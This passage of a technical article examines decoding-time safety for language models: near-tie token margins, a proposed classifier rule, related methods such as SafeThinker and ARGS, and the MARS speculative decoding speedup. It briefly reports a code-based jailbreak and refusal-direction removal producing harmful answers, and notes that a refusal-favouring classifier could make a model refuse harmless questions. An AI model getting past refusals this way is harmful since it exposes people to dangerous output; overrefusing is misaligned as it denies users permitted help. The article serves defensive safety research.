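Xie and colleagues settled on 0.5. The harmless requests were chosen to provoke mistaken refusals, so the last column overstates how often ordinary users would see one. Conversation quality also fell, from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10 on a chat benchmark. Even with the method, the code-based attack succeeded against Mistral-7B 73.5% of the time, and removing the refusal direction from the trained Llama 2 model produced harmful answers to 36.9% of requests.

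The results suggest that training can make a model likely to refuse even after a harmful opening, where an ordinary chat model would usually continue. The researchers didn't measure token margins, however.

### A safety rule for near-ties

None of these methods uses a small margin as the signal to intervene on safety grounds. A rule that did could work like this:

1. At each step, calculate the top-two margin. If it is at or above a threshold τ, choose a token as usual.
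2. If it is below τ, write a short continuation from each of the top two tokens.
3. Have a safety classifier score both continuations.
4. Keep the token whose continuation is safer. If the scores are about equal, choose as usual.

The rule would run as often as a margin monitor flags a token. For a 500-token answer from Llama-3.1-8B, 20-token continuations would add about 830 tokens at a threshold of 0.5 and 3,700 at a threshold of 4, and the classifier would have to read two continuations each time. Models that have small margins more often would generate more extra tokens, about 8,200 at a threshold of 4 for Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's small Qwen model.

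The system could avoid most of this by keeping the whole safer continuation and discarding only the other one. If near-ties are spread evenly, that would take about 12 comparisons and 230 extra tokens at a threshold of 0.5, or 21 comparisons and 410 extra tokens at a threshold of 4. But the rule would then skip any near-ties in the text it kept.

Classifier mistakes would usually do little harm to the wording. At a threshold of 0.5, the runner-up has at least 38% of the probability that the top two tokens share, so the rule only switches to a token the model might well have chosen anyway. Refusals are the exception. Suppose a harmless question leaves "Sorry" nearly tied with a helpful opening, and the model refuses 40% of the time. A classifier that rates every refusal as the safer answer would make the model refuse every time, so the classifier would need to score helpfulness too.

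Like a margin monitor, the rule does nothing about confident harmful choices. It could also miss a harmful turn that becomes apparent only after the 20-token continuation.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of this rule in 2025 or 2026, but a few methods come close. Two of them use disagreement between models as the trigger. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), a small safety-trained model drafts tokens and a large model checks them. The system switches between a scheme that favors usefulness and one that favors safety based on how often the two models match. *SafeThinker* (2026) compares the predictions of an original model and a safety expert at each step, for requests that an earlier filter has marked as uncertain. It blends the predictions if they are similar and takes the expert's top token if they differ too much.

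Disagreement between the original model and the expert is probably a better trigger than a near-tie. If the original model gives "Sure" 99% and the expert gives "I" 99%, neither is near a tie, but they clearly disagree. A disagreement trigger also ignores most harmless near-ties, because two models that are both nearly tied between "big" and "large" still agree. However, it requires running a second model.

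The closest match in form is a baseline that Hu and colleagues tested, called ARGS. A guard model gives each of the leading candidate tokens a safety score r, and the system adds β · r to the token's logit. Under greedy decoding, the runner-up overtakes the leader only if

β · (r₂ − r₁) > ℓ₍₁₎ − ℓ₍₂₎

With a small β, this changes only close choices, much as an explicit threshold would, unless the difference in safety is large enough to overturn a wider margin. A fixed threshold doesn't allow that exception. But ARGS scores single tokens, and a first word such as "I" may reveal little about the rest of the answer.

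### Faster decoding that relaxes checks at near-ties

While safety researchers have hardly used near-ties as a trigger, engineers already use them to save time. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Under greedy decoding, the large model normally rejects any token that isn't its own top choice, and everything drafted after it. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, relax this check. They also accept the large model's second choice if its logit is more than 90% of the top one:

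ℓ₍₂₎ / ℓ₍₁₎ > 0.9, which for positive logits means ℓ₍₁₎ − ℓ₍₂₎ < 0.1 · ℓ₍₁₎

The threshold therefore depends on the size of the top logit. If the top logit is 20, MARS accepts a runner-up that is up to 2 logits behind, so the top token can be up to 7.4 times as likely as the runner-up. If it is 30, the limit is 3 logits, or a factor of 20. Many of these steps wouldn't count as near-ties at a threshold of 0.5. Adding 10 to every logit also changes the ratio without changing the probabilities. For a pair at 20 and 18, the ratio rises from 0.90 to 0.93.

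MARS made Llama-3.1-8B 4.0 times as fast as ordinary decoding, compared with 3.2 times for the same drafting method with the usual check. Quality barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 29.67 on Chinese-to-English translation with MARS and 29.71 without it. Most of the choices MARS leaves to the draft model therefore seem to matter little for ordinary tasks, as one would expect if they are mainly choices of wording.

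The effect of MARS on safety is unknown because Song and colleagues evaluated it on chat, code, maths, instruction following, translation and summarisation, and none of these benchmarks measures refusals or harmful answers. If some refusals depend on close choices, MARS lets a small draft model make those choices, and average scores on ordinary tasks wouldn't reveal a resulting change in refusals. Testing the same harmful requests under the strict and relaxed checks would show whether the rate of harmful answers changes.
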